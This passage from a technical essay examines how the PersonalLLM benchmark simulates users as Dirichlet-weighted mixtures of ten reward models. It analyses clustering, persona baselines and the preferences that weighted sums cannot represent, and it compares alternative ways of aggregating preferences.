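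Several later studies use the low setting. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, examined whether personalised reward models serve people with rare preferences less well. They simulated 100 users with α set to 0.001, calculated each user's scores as a plain weighted sum, and kept only the best and worst of the eight responses to each prompt. They don't mention any rescaling, but rescaling would have changed few of their users' choices.

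The omission matters more when a study compares several settings. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 users at each of three values of α, again describing a plain weighted sum. They then trained a global reward model, which applies one standard to everybody, and tested how often it picked the response a user preferred. Its accuracy rose from 86.4 per cent at α = 0.001 to 93.2 per cent at α = 0.1. The rise has at least two possible explanations. The more natural one is that users who mix several models have more moderate tastes, and so resemble one another. The other is that one or two models had much larger scores than the rest, so most users who mixed them with other models followed the same one or two. Repeating the experiment with standardised scores would separate these explanations.

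Scale also causes a problem when researchers average rewards over users. Zollo and colleagues judge personalised chatbots partly by the reward their answers earn from 1,000 test users. If there were only two users, one with all their weight on P and the other with all theirs on Q, a chatbot that gives both response A would earn 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. A chatbot that gives both response C would earn 0 and 10, an average of 5. The second chatbot scores more than three times as high, even though each gives one user their first choice and the other their last. Concentrating the weights doesn't help, since each user here already has all their weight on one model. Zollo and colleagues also report how often users prefer the chatbot's answer to GPT-4o's, which avoids the problem because each user's comparison counts once.

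A chatbot's new answers need new scores, and scoring them in larger batches can bring back the batch-size problem that Zollo and colleagues avoided by scoring answers one at a time. When a researcher compares the new answers with the stored ones, any resulting change in the scores affects only one side and doesn't cancel. The error in a user's total is the sum of each model's score change multiplied by that model's weight. It matters most when a heavily weighted model's scores are unstable and the answers' totals are close.

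*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) avoids adding scores. It treats each of PersonalLLM's ten reward models as one user and records only which of two responses that model scores higher. Because the models agreed so often, the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three dissented from the majority. They trained a personalised model on the choices of nine reward models, then adapted it to the tenth using 50 of that model's choices, and repeated this with each reward model held out in turn. In most cases, the personalised model did at least as well as one that ignored who was choosing. This approach avoids the problems of interpreting weights and reconciling score scales, but it limits the population to ten users.

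## Drawing a population of users

Treating each of the ten reward models as one user would give only ten users, too few to test a method that learns from thousands of earlier users. Zollo and colleagues therefore draw each user's weights on the reward models at random from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's concentration parameter, α, controls both how many reward models influence a user and how much users differ from one another.

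### How the draw works

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. In PersonalLLM each list has ten numbers, one per base reward model, and α is the same for all ten, which makes the distribution symmetric. The probability density of a list is

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_{10}) \propto \prod_{b=1}^{10} w_b^{\alpha - 1}$$

When α is 1, the exponent is zero and every list is equally likely. When α is above 1, lists whose weights are roughly equal are more likely. When α is below 1, the exponent is negative and the density is highest where most weights are close to zero. The weights must add up to one, so nearly all the weight falls on one or two models.

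An urn produces the same distribution and makes α easier to picture. The urn starts with an amount α of each of ten colours. Each step picks a colour with probability proportional to its amount and adds one whole ball of that colour. After many steps, the proportions are one draw from the Dirichlet distribution. With α at 0.05, the urn starts with half a ball in total, so the first ball added is more than everything already there. The second ball has the same colour as the first with probability 1.05/1.5, or 0.70.

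That probability also measures how concentrated the weights are. If the final proportions are $w_1$ to $w_{10}$, two balls match with a probability equal to the sum of the squared weights. Averaged over all possible draws, this must equal the chance that the second ball matches the first:

$$E\left[\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^2\right] = \frac{\alpha + 1}{10\alpha + 1}$$

The sum of a user's squared weights is 1 if the user puts all their weight on one model and 0.1 if the user weights all ten equally. If $k$ models share the weight equally, the sum is $1/k$, so its inverse is roughly the number of models that matter to the user.

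| α | Expected sum of squared weights | Models that matter | Users with over half their weight on one model | Users with over 0.9 on one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1.0 | over 99% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.1 | over 99% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 91% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 77% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 2% | almost none |

At α = 0.05, the setting for the personalisation experiments, most of 1,000 simulated users fall into ten clusters of about 90. Each cluster surrounds an archetype, a user whose preferences match one reward model exactly. Another 90 or so users lie between the clusters. This assumes that the models' scores vary by similar amounts. Zollo and colleagues noticed tight clustering at α = 0.01 and considered that setting too low, but users still cluster at 0.05, though less tightly.

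The clusters should make it easier to learn from earlier simulated users than from earlier real ones. If every user followed exactly one of the ten models, all ten would appear, on average, within the first 30 users. In the cold-start experiment, which has 10,000 earlier users, a newcomer with a dominant model shares it with about 900 of them. Yet Zollo and colleagues' lookup method took little advantage of this. It found the 20 earlier users most similar to the newcomer and gave the chatbot three examples from their histories, which worked only slightly better than using the newcomer's own history.

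### Why a larger α brings users together

Raising α makes users more alike, because each user's weights spread more evenly across the models and every mixture moves closer to the same equal average.

To see by how much, suppose that all ten models' scores have the same spread and that any two models' scores have a correlation of $\rho$. Write $S$ for the expected sum of squared weights. The correlation between two users' scores is then roughly

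$$\frac{\rho + 0.1\,(1 - \rho)}{\rho + S\,(1 - \rho)}$$

The numerator doesn't depend on α, because two independently drawn users overlap by the same amount on average whatever α is, so only $S$ changes with α. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the correlation between users is about 0.57 at α = 0.01, 0.65 at α = 0.05 and 0.93 at α = 1. This increase is the more natural explanation for Bose and colleagues' finding that a single global reward model became more accurate as α rose.

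The variances of the ten weights add up to $S - 0.1$, so simulated users can differ greatly only if each of them relies on very few models. Real people can differ greatly even when each of them cares about many things. Someone may care about accuracy, warmth, brevity, humour and caution and still want something quite different from a neighbour who also cares about five things.

The same is true of any distribution of non-negative weights that add up to one. If each user gives equal weight to five of the ten models and none to the rest, $S$ is 0.2 and the total variance can be at most 0.1, compared with 0.6 at α = 0.05. More base models would help if they really differ. With 100, users who each rely on five could have almost nothing in common.

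### How much the simulated users disagree

Zollo and colleagues drew 1,000 users at each of three values of α (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). Each user picked the best of the eight responses to each of the 1,000 test prompts. A majority of users chose the same response on only about half of the prompts. On roughly 60 per cent of prompts, at least five of the eight responses were at least one user's first choice. Users also spread their choices fairly widely across the eight chatbots that wrote the responses. As expected from the calculation above, preferences became more uniform as α rose.

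At the lowest of the three settings, each reward model controls about a tenth of the votes. A response then wins a majority only if it is the favourite of at least six of the ten models, so counting ten votes per prompt would give nearly the same result as simulating 1,000 users. If the models picked favourites at random, at least six would agree on fewer than one prompt in 200, and their favourites would include at least five different responses on 94 per cent of prompts. The models agree far more than that, but the test can't show how much of their remaining disagreement resembles differences in human taste.

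In a second analysis, with α at 0.05, Zollo and colleagues examined what the users like. For each of the 1,000 users, they took the best and worst response to every test prompt and fitted a logistic regression to predict which was which from the responses' features. One set of regressions used tone and content, with existing classifiers scoring formality, educational value, and emotions such as caring, excitement and optimism. Another used form, including the number of words, list items, punctuation marks, adjectives and adverbs.

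Most users preferred educational responses and disliked very formal ones, though to different degrees. The population had no shared preference for length or bullet points. This is reassuring, because users who all liked long answers would be of little use for testing personalisation.

The evidence on length is weaker than it looks, however. Zollo and colleagues set out to collect responses of similar length, so a preference about length would have less effect. Their features also overlap heavily, because a longer response has more tokens, unique words, stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") and punctuation. When features rise and fall together, a regression can divide one preference among them almost arbitrarily. Two users who like long responses equally might get opposite coefficients for the number of tokens, with other coefficients making up the difference. A regression on length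 alone would settle the matter. The users also cluster, so the 1,000 sets of coefficients are closer to ten independent cases.

The third test is the most relevant to realism, because it asks whether users disagree in the right places. It measures disagreement by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of users who pick response $k$. Entropy is 0 when everyone picks the same response and 3 when the users divide evenly among all eight. It was higher on prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where".

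People would presumably show the same pattern, and a population that chose at random would not. But the pattern could also arise without anything like taste. Reward models can agree on whether an answer gives the right date but have little shared basis for ranking eight competent poems, so each model's idiosyncrasies would decide more of the choices. Telling the two explanations apart would require people's choices among the same poems.

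### The comparison with persona prompting

Zollo and colleagues also ran the first test on a persona-prompted population, which was much less diverse. A majority of the personas chose the same response on close to 90 per cent of the prompts, and at least five responses were each some persona's favourite on about 30 per cent. The personas also strongly preferred the responses of four of the eight chatbots.

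The persona-prompting baseline used only one reward model, the sfairXC model built on Llama 3, which is also one of PersonalLLM's ten. Zollo and colleagues drew 500 descriptions of people at random from PersonaHub, a very large database of personas, and had this model score the responses with each description in its prompt. They were therefore comparing ten reward models with one. The personas could only change that one model's ranking, and the model was not specifically trained to score a response differently for a nurse than for a lawyer. The comparison also set 500 personas against 1,000 weighted users. This can affect the count of responses with at least one supporter, which can only grow as more users vote, but the majority figures don't have this problem.

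More recent work suggests that text about a user can have little effect on a reward model even when the model has been trained to use it. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised reward models that read a user's past choices in the prompt, with PersonalLLM's simulated users as one of its three benchmarks. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that every response the user had liked appeared as disliked and vice versa, only 14 per cent of the initially correct predictions changed. Past choices aren't persona descriptions, but a reward model without this training is unlikely to respond more to a description than these models did to direct evidence of a user's preferences.

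Language models that role-play a person and judge answers may behave differently. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, had a recent OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, act as students and choose between tutors' answers written in six teaching styles. On their three evaluation sets, differences between students in which styles they liked accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in the answers' scores, and preferences that all students shared for only 7 to 13 per cent. Most of the rest came from differences between questions.

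So persona prompting doesn't necessarily produce a uniform population. Puech and colleagues made disagreement easier, though, by including in each student's profile the kind of explanation the student likes, and by using six deliberately different answers. A PersonaHub description may include little beyond a person's job, and PersonalLLM's eight responses weren't written to contrast. Researchers can also supply much more detail about real people. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each PRISM participant's demographics, instructions for how a chatbot should behave, and description of their values.

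PersonalLLM's result is best read as a finding about one reward model with short personas. A fairer comparison would give the same personas to several language model judges, have them choose among the same eight responses, and use equal numbers of simulated users for each method. Prompting all ten reward models with the personas would also show how much of PersonalLLM's advantage comes from having ten models.

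### Other ways to draw users

The simplest alternative is to skip the weights and treat each reward model as one user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* did this with PersonalLLM's ten reward models, and also with eight public reward models on UltraFeedback, a large public collection of prompts and responses. A Dirichlet population with α near zero is almost the same, except that it has many copies of each user.

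Zhao and colleagues kept the Dirichlet distribution but needed to know which of their 100 users, drawn at α = 0.001, had rare preferences. Each user had 20 training examples and 20 test examples. For every user they calculated a support rate, the average share of the other users who agree with that user's choices:

$$\text{support} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{99}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices the user made, and $m_i$ is how many of the other 99 users would make choice $i$ the same way. The 15 per cent of users with the lowest support became the minority. A reward model with no information about users picked the preferred response 87.9 per cent of the time for the majority and 56.7 per cent for the minority. Zhao and colleagues' method raised the minority figure to 75.0 per cent.

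At this setting, about ten users follow each reward model, so the 15 minority users are probably those who follow the one or two models that disagree most with the rest. PKU-Alignment's cost model is an obvious candidate, because it does poorly on mathematics and its sign is in doubt. If it is one of them, part of the improvement for "minority users" comes from better predicting a model that ranks harmfulness. The minority's test set is also small, with 15 users and 300 comparisons.

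Their second population has 500 users, each directly assigned one of five preferred styles. Of these users, 60 per cent prefer academic style, 25 per cent prefer business style, and 5 per cent prefer each of the other three. This gives a researcher exact control over which group is the majority, but it makes everyone in a group identical.

Users built from traits can resemble one another in some respects and differ in others, whereas two users near different corners of a Dirichlet distribution have almost no weight in common. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes. A language model plays each user to judge responses. Puech and colleagues combined seven traits, such as explanation style, answer length and tone, into 3,072 possible students and used 350 of them. In another version, they also gave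 each student two quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

Puech and colleagues also built a simulator without any language model, to find out how much a method's success depends on the shape of the population. A user in it is a list of eight preference weights, which can be negative. The 300 users in each run come from one of four populations:

- **Fixed types:** every user is an exact copy of one of two, four or eight types.
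- **A cloud:** users scatter around a shared average.
- **A low-rank cloud:** users scatter mostly along two shared directions, so that several weights rise and fall together.
- **A null population:** users point in random directions and have no shared structure.

The null population is a control in which earlier users carry no useful information about the next one, so a method that learns from them can't gain anything and may do harm. Puech and colleagues measured how far the answers a method displayed fell short of the best available. On the null population, their own method without a safeguard did 13 per cent worse than learning each user from scratch. When they added a check that uses earlier users only if those users have helped to predict later ones, the difference shrank to within noise.

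In the structured populations, the method gained most when users came in a few fixed types and least when they were spread out without clusters. PersonalLLM draws its users from a Dirichlet distribution, and a small α produces a population close to ten fixed types. Methods that learn across users are therefore likely to look better on such a population than on one without clusters. Zollo and colleagues report no equivalent of the null population, and changing α wouldn't provide one, since every user is a mixture of the same ten models.

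### What the symmetric Dirichlet assumes

Because α is the same for all ten models, each has an average weight of 0.1, including the cost model and the three from OpenAssistant. Even if nine in ten real people liked the kind of answer that one model scores highly, that model would have the largest weight for only one simulated user in ten.

A Dirichlet distribution also rules out positively correlated tastes. The correlation between any two weights is −1/9, as it must be for ten interchangeable numbers that add up to one. A user's weight on one model is also independent of how they divide the remainder among the other nine, a property called neutrality. People who want a chatbot to be cautious about medicine may well want it to be cautious about the law too. If separate reward models reflected those two preferences, users in a Dirichlet population would not tend to hold both.

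This method can only produce groups of users clustered around each of the ten reward models, all with the same expected size. It can't make a fifth of the users share a particular blend, such as half their weight on one model and a quarter on each of two others.

These assumptions concern the weights, so the users' choices can still show a majority. If five of the ten models rank responses similarly, about half the users will tend to agree, and users who follow an unusual model will be in a minority. This is why Zhao and colleagues found a minority even though they hadn't built one into the population. But the size of the majority depends on which reward models developers happened to publish. Adding three more models that rank responses like those five would enlarge the majority without any change in people's preferences.

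### What a distribution fitted to people would need

A separate concentration parameter for each model would let some models be more popular than others, but neutrality would remain. A logistic-normal distribution is more flexible. It draws correlated numbers from a normal distribution, exponentiates them, and divides each by their total, so weights can rise and fall together. With ten models, it has 54 parameters to estimate, made up of nine averages and 45 variances and covariances. A mixture of several such distributions could also represent groups of users.

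To estimate these numbers, researchers would need several choices from each of many people, and scores from all ten reward models for the responses those people saw. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* provides theory that can help them decide how many people to recruit and how many choices to collect from each. It puts an upper limit on the gap between a reward model's error on the people in its training data and its error on people in general. Researchers can bring this limit down to zero by recruiting more people, but not by collecting more choices from the same people. For a fixed total number of choices, the limit is lowest when each person makes only one. But estimating how people differ requires at least a few choices from each person, because a single choice can't separate a person's taste from chance.

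People also choose inconsistently, while a PersonalLLM user always picks the response with the highest total. Ignoring this when estimating people's preferences from their choices would exaggerate how much they differ. If everyone in a population had a 50 per cent chance of picking the longer answer each time, about 11 per cent of them would still pick it at least eight times or at most twice in ten choices, and would seem to have a strong preference. Estimating the whole population and its individuals together, with a setting for how consistently people choose, can reduce this error because it keeps the estimate for someone with few choices close to what is typical.

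Puech and colleagues do something similar with their simulated students, refitting a mixture of normal distributions to everyone's choices after each session. In their development data, one normal distribution with estimated covariances did about as well as the mixture. Replacing it with a single tight type, which ignores how students vary around their average, made the shortfall 16 per cent larger. If people resemble these students, getting the covariances right matters more than finding distinct groups, and a Dirichlet distribution doesn't allow covariances to be set freely.

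Their safeguard could also be adapted to test a fitted population. Before each choice, it compares a prediction that starts from what earlier users were like with one that starts from scratch. Researchers could run the same comparison on people left out of the fit, starting one prediction from the fitted distribution and the other from the symmetric Dirichlet distribution. If the fitted distribution didn't predict those people's first few choices better, there would be little reason to prefer it.

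## Preferences that a weighted sum cannot represent

Fitting the distribution to people would give more realistic weights, but every user drawn from it would still judge responses by a weighted sum of ten scores. Some ordinary preferences can't be represented that way, whatever the weights.

### When all the base models agree

If all ten reward models score response A above response B, every simulated user prefers A. The user's preference is the sum of ten positive differences, each multiplied by a weight that is never negative, so it can't favour B. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on their poem, and all ten models score an encouraging reply above a blunt one. Some real poets would surely prefer the blunt reply, but no simulated user would, however many we simulate.

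This could affect many choices. If scores are normally distributed and any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, all ten models will agree on which response is better in two of every eleven pairs. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so no simulated user could disagree with the models on about five of them.

Social choice theorists call this property Pareto optimality and usually want it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) applies it to rewards learned from many voters, requiring that if every voter ranks one response above another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. This makes sense for a group decision, but a simulated user represents one person, who can disagree with ten reward models.

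The limit probably does little harm when the models all score a response lower because it contains a mistake, since most people would reject that response too. It matters more when the models agree because their developers trained them in similar ways, which may be why they all score encouraging responses higher.

Negative weights remove the limit. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) use them to let one user reward what another penalises. They point out that signed weights on a reward function $v$ can represent the same users as non-negative weights on both $v$ and $-v$, and both approaches did equally well on their artificial users. A researcher could therefore get the same effect in PersonalLLM by adding a negated copy of each of the ten models.

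The price is that some users would reward what the models learned to penalise, including errors and nonsense. In terms of the shared quality $q$ and the part $e_b$ peculiar to each model, a user's total is

$$R_i = \Bigl(\sum_{b} w_{i,b}\Bigr)\, q + \sum_{b} w_{i,b}\, e_b$$

If a researcher drew the weights from a distribution centred on zero, the weights would sum to less than zero for half the simulated users. Those users would prefer the worse response whenever two responses differed much in quality.

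A compromise is to allow negative weights but still make them add up to one, so that every user values shared quality equally. Suppose a user has weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on two models, which score A above B by 1 and by 4. The user's total is 0.5 higher for B, although both models score A higher. If the second model's gap is large because it overrates flattery in A, the weights plausibly describe a person who dislikes flattery. But if the gap is large because only the second model detected an error in B, the user prefers B because of its error. The models' scores must also be on a common scale, or the weights won't cancel the right amounts.

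### Wanting two things at once

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis, and two reward models score the responses, one for clarity and the other for warmth. A clear but cold response scores (1, 0), a warm but vague one scores (0, 1), and a balanced one scores (0.45, 0.45). Many people would pick the balanced response, but no simulated user would, because the balanced response totals 0.45 whatever the weights are, and one of the other two always gets at least 0.5.

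Raising the balanced response's scores to 0.55 makes it the favourite of users whose weight on clarity is between 0.45 and 0.55. With two models and the concentration parameter α at 0.05, only about one user in a hundred falls in that range. Negative weights don't help either, because they make the original balanced response win only for users who dislike both clarity and warmth.

Researchers who train systems on several goals at once have long known about this problem. They call the weighted sum linear scalarisation, and they use the term Pareto front for the set of options that no other option beats on every goal. All three responses are on the front, but on a graph the balanced response lies below the straight line that joins the other two. A weighted sum picks the point furthest in the direction set by the weights, and one of the other two is always further in that direction than the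 balanced response. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes this as a fundamental limitation of methods that let a user steer a chatbot by setting weights.

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) offers the best reply, proving that weighted sums can recover the whole front if a chatbot can produce any mixture of responses. A chatbot that gives the clear response half the time and the warm one half the time averages 0.5 on both goals, which beats the balanced response. This is a good reply if a developer cares about a chatbot's average scores. But a PersonalLLM user picks one of eight fixed responses, and a patient who reads one explanation gets either clarity or warmth.

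Several other rules do pick the balanced response. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a family of rules called p-norms:

$$R_i = \Bigl(\sum_{b} w_{i,b}\, RM_b^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary weighted sum. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit as $p$ goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. Chebyshev scalarisation instead sets an ideal point, here (1, 1), and picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall from it is smallest. The table applies these rules with equal weights.

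| Rule | Clear (1, 0) | Warm (0, 1) | Balanced (0.45, 0.45) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Clear or warm (tie) |
| p-norm with p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Balanced |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Balanced |
| Chebyshev (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Balanced |

Users can still differ under these rules. With Chebyshev scalarisation, for example, users choose the balanced response when their weight on clarity is between about 0.35 and 0.65, the clear response when it is higher, and the warm one when it is lower. Xiong and Singh also let each group of users have its own $p$, so users can differ in how much they mind a weakness as well as in what they value.

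With a non-linear rule, the arbitrary constant in each model's scores no longer cancels when we compare responses, as it does with a weighted sum. If we add 1 to every clarity score in the example, the p-norm switches from the balanced response to the warm one, so the choice would depend on an arbitrary result of training. Raw scores can also be negative, in which case the p-norm isn't defined.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by measuring each score against that of a reference response. Adding weights to their formula gives

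$$R_i(x, y) = \sum_{b} w_{i,b}\, \log \sigma\bigl(RM_b(x, y) - RM_b(x, y_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that a response beats the reference on one quality. With equal weights, the sum ranks responses by the probability that they beat it on every quality, assuming that the judgements are independent.

In the paper's example, one response beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two qualities, and another does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. Adding the raw scores gives them the same total. The new rule compares their probabilities of beating the reference on both qualities, which are 81 and 45 per cent, so the balanced response wins. When Wang and colleagues trained a small chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, the new rule worked substantially better than adding raw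 scores, although another model, rather than people, judged the results. PersonalLLM already compares new responses with GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's response could serve as the reference there.

Most developers still add scores, partly because sums are easier to train on. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several non-linear rules for combining scores made a standard training algorithm, PPO, perform worse. This could matter to a researcher who trains a chatbot on simulated users' rewards. It isn't a reason to avoid non-linear rules when simulated users only choose among existing responses, because finding the lowest of ten scores is as easy as adding them.

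### One set of weights for every prompt

With negative values allowed, ten weights can usually produce any of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight responses to a single prompt. But a PersonalLLM user applies the same weights to all 10,402 prompts, so a preference on one prompt limits the possible preferences on the others.

Suppose a programmer wants short answers about code and long ones about medicine, and that one reward model favours short answers while another favours long ones. On a coding prompt, the first model scores the short answer 2 points higher than the long one, and the second scores it 1 point lower. On a medical prompt, the first scores the short answer 1 point higher, and the second scores it 2 points lower.

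| Weight on the model that favours short answers | Code | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Long | Long |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Short | Long |
| Above 2/3 | Short | Short |

This population does include the programmer, but only because both models already scored short answers higher for code than for medicine. With α at 0.05, about 3 per cent of users would have suitable weights. The population can't include a doctor with the opposite preference, who wants brief medical answers and a full explanation of any code, because that would require a weight both below one third and above two thirds.

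The weights could instead depend on the prompt, replacing $w_{i,b}$ with $w_{i,b}(x)$. The simplest version gives each user a separate set of weights for each topic, which takes 50 weights per user with ten models and five topics. But then learning a user's taste in code would not help a chatbot predict their taste in medical advice. A better version would sample each user's topic weights from a distribution centered on that user's average weights, so that what a chatbot learns on one topic would help somewhat on another.

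Recommender systems have the same limitation. Many rank items by a weighted sum of predicted user actions, such as clicks and saves, usually with the same weights for every request. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a system for Pinterest that chooses the weights separately for each request.

### Thresholds and vetoes

A user may want the funniest answer that is safe enough. A weighted sum can't represent this preference, because each extra point of safety adds the same amount to the total, however safe the answer already is. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues that some scores need only pass a threshold. For one harmlessness model, whose scores run from −36 to 0, it suggests a threshold of −12, above which responses are usually acceptable.

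A veto is a threshold that a response must meet, however good it is in other ways. A weighted sum cannot represent a veto on unsafe responses if style scores have no limit, because a large enough advantage in style will always make up for a failure in safety. Real scores do have limits, so a large enough weight on safety works as a veto. For example, if unsafe responses score at least 5 points lower for safety than safe ones, style scores never differ by more than 10, and the two weights sum to 1, then any weight on safety above two thirds ranks every safe response above every unsafe one.

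But a weight that large also makes trivial differences in safety matter. The user would reject anything dangerous, as intended, but would also let half a point of safety outweigh a whole point of style when choosing between two harmless responses, such as two jokes.

A strict order of priority makes this worse. *SPA* (2025) trains chatbots to put harmlessness first and to consider helpfulness only after that. A user who applied such an order to raw scores would let any difference in harmlessness, however small, decide the choice. It is more realistic to combine a veto with a threshold:

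$$R_i(x, y) = \begin{cases} \sum_{b} w_{i,b}\, RM_b(x, y) & \text{if } RM_s(x, y) \ge t_i(x) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $RM_s$ is the safety model's score and $t_i(x)$ is the lowest score that user $i$ accepts on that prompt. More cautious users have higher thresholds. The sum leaves out the safety model because its score has already been used to filter the responses, and users judge the remaining ones by their other tastes. The threshold has to depend on the prompt because the constant in a reward model's scores can differ between prompts. Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as their reference for harmlessness, and a threshold could start from the score of such a reply.

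The formula also works as a soft threshold. When a response goes from beating the reference 99 per cent of the time to 99.9 per cent, its raw score rises by 2.3, but its transformed score rises by only 0.009. Below the reference, each point lost from the raw score soon lowers the transformed score by nearly a full point. This single change to the sum can therefore represent both users who want balance and users who stop caring once something is good enough, but it can't represent an absolute veto.

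None of these rules helps when the veto concerns something the base models don't measure. A person with a nut allergy will reject a recipe with almonds, but a general reward model probably won't score the recipe lower for containing them.

### Inconsistency and change

Unlike PersonalLLM's users, people contradict themselves, especially when two responses are nearly as good as each other. A logistic choice rule adds this kind of noise by giving each response a probability:

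$$P_i(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{R_i(x, y)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{R_i(x, y_k)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how erratic the user is. Suppose there are only two responses, with totals of 2.0 and 1.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the user picks the better one 99 per cent of the time. This falls to 73 per cent at 0.5 and 56 per cent at 2. At a temperature of 0.5, a user who faced the same choice twice would repeat their answer only 61 per cent of the time. Researchers could set the temperature by asking real people to repeat some of their choices.

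The rule makes each mistake independent of the others. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for its method of estimating a user's weights from pairwise choices. But real inconsistency has causes that persist or recur. A tired person may choose carelessly for an hour, and some people tend to pick whichever response they read first.

Shen and colleagues guard against order effects by having their simulated users, played by language models, judge each pair in both orders. The method learns only from choices that are the same both times. This gives cleaner data but discards many of the hesitant choices that a real chatbot would have to learn from.

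The logistic rule also cannot represent circular preferences. Each response has one total, so if a user usually picks A over B and B over C, the user must usually pick A over C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences violate this assumption in practice. A person might choose a funnier answer over a clearer one and the clearer one over a shorter one, but choose the shorter one over the funnier one because the joke seems too long.

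The rule also handles near-duplicates badly. Suppose a user is equally likely to choose a recipe or a restaurant recommendation. If a second chatbot offers almost the same recipe, the three responses have equal totals and each gets a third of the choices, so the chance of choosing a recipe rises from a half to two thirds. PersonalLLM's eight chatbots often write similar answers, so adding noise this way would favour whatever most of them wrote.

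Adding noise to simulated users' choices can't represent changing tastes. Noise averages out as a chatbot collects more choices, but when a person's taste changes, their old choices become misleading. A method that gives equal weight to a user's whole history could therefore do well with noisy users and badly with users whose tastes change. Zollo and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work and suggest a version of the benchmark that requires methods to balance stability against adaptability. The simplest such version would redraw some users' weights halfway through their histories. It still wouldn't represent people whose tastes change because of what the chatbot shows them, a feedback loop that Zollo and colleagues list among the risks of personalisation.

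### Ideal points and types of user

Many preferences peak at a middle value. A reader may want an answer of about 300 words and dislike both 100 and 800. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward cannot represent such a preference. They place three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and give each a reward proportional to its position. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. The other four rankings are impossible, including both that put the middle response first.

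Ideal-point models, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced, assume that each person has a favourite point and prefers whatever is closest to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists have long used them to represent differences in opinion. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply them to chatbots. If $\mathbf{a}_i$ is user $i$'s ideal point and $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are the positions of two responses, the chance that the user prefers the first is

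$$P_i(\mathbf{x} \succ \mathbf{x}') = h\bigl(\lVert \mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{a}_i \rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{a}_i \rVert^2\bigr)$$

The function $h$ turns the difference in squared distance into a probability. It can be the logistic function or any other function that increases with the difference and equals one half at zero, and in principle it can differ between users. A user with an ideal point at 1 now picks the middle of Nasipuri and colleagues' three responses. A patient with an ideal point at (1, 1) picks the balanced explanation because its squared distance from that point is 0.61, compared with 1 for each of the others.

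PAL learns a transformation of a language model's internal representation in which distance reflects preference, so nobody has to specify in advance which features of a response matter. In its Model A, each user's ideal point is a mixture of a few prototype points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. PersonalLLM's construction is similar, but it mixes scores rather than points. PAL's Model B lets the ideal point change with the prompt, so a user could prefer short answers about code and long ones about medicine.

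Ideal points and weighted sums are closer than they look. In one dimension, the negative squared distance is

$$-(x - a_i)^2 = -x^2 + 2a_i x - a_i^2$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels. This leaves a weighted sum of two scores: $x$, with a personal weight of $2a_i$, and $-x^2$, with a weight of 1 for everybody. A researcher could therefore give PersonalLLM's users ideal points by adding one more base function that penalises extremes. Similarly, Bose and colleagues show that PAL's Model B is a special case of their own weighted sum, with base functions that depend on both the prompt and the response.

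Another alternative is to sort people into types and train a separate reward model for each. A type can have any preferences that a reward model can learn, including vetoes and tastes that vary by topic. However, this method treats everyone of one type as identical, and each type needs enough data of its own.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried this with 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They split the people into two groups and trained a model for each. The group models picked the preferred summary 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a model trained on everyone. All three scores are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they provide little evidence about whether types describe people well. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary.

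### The defence of linearity

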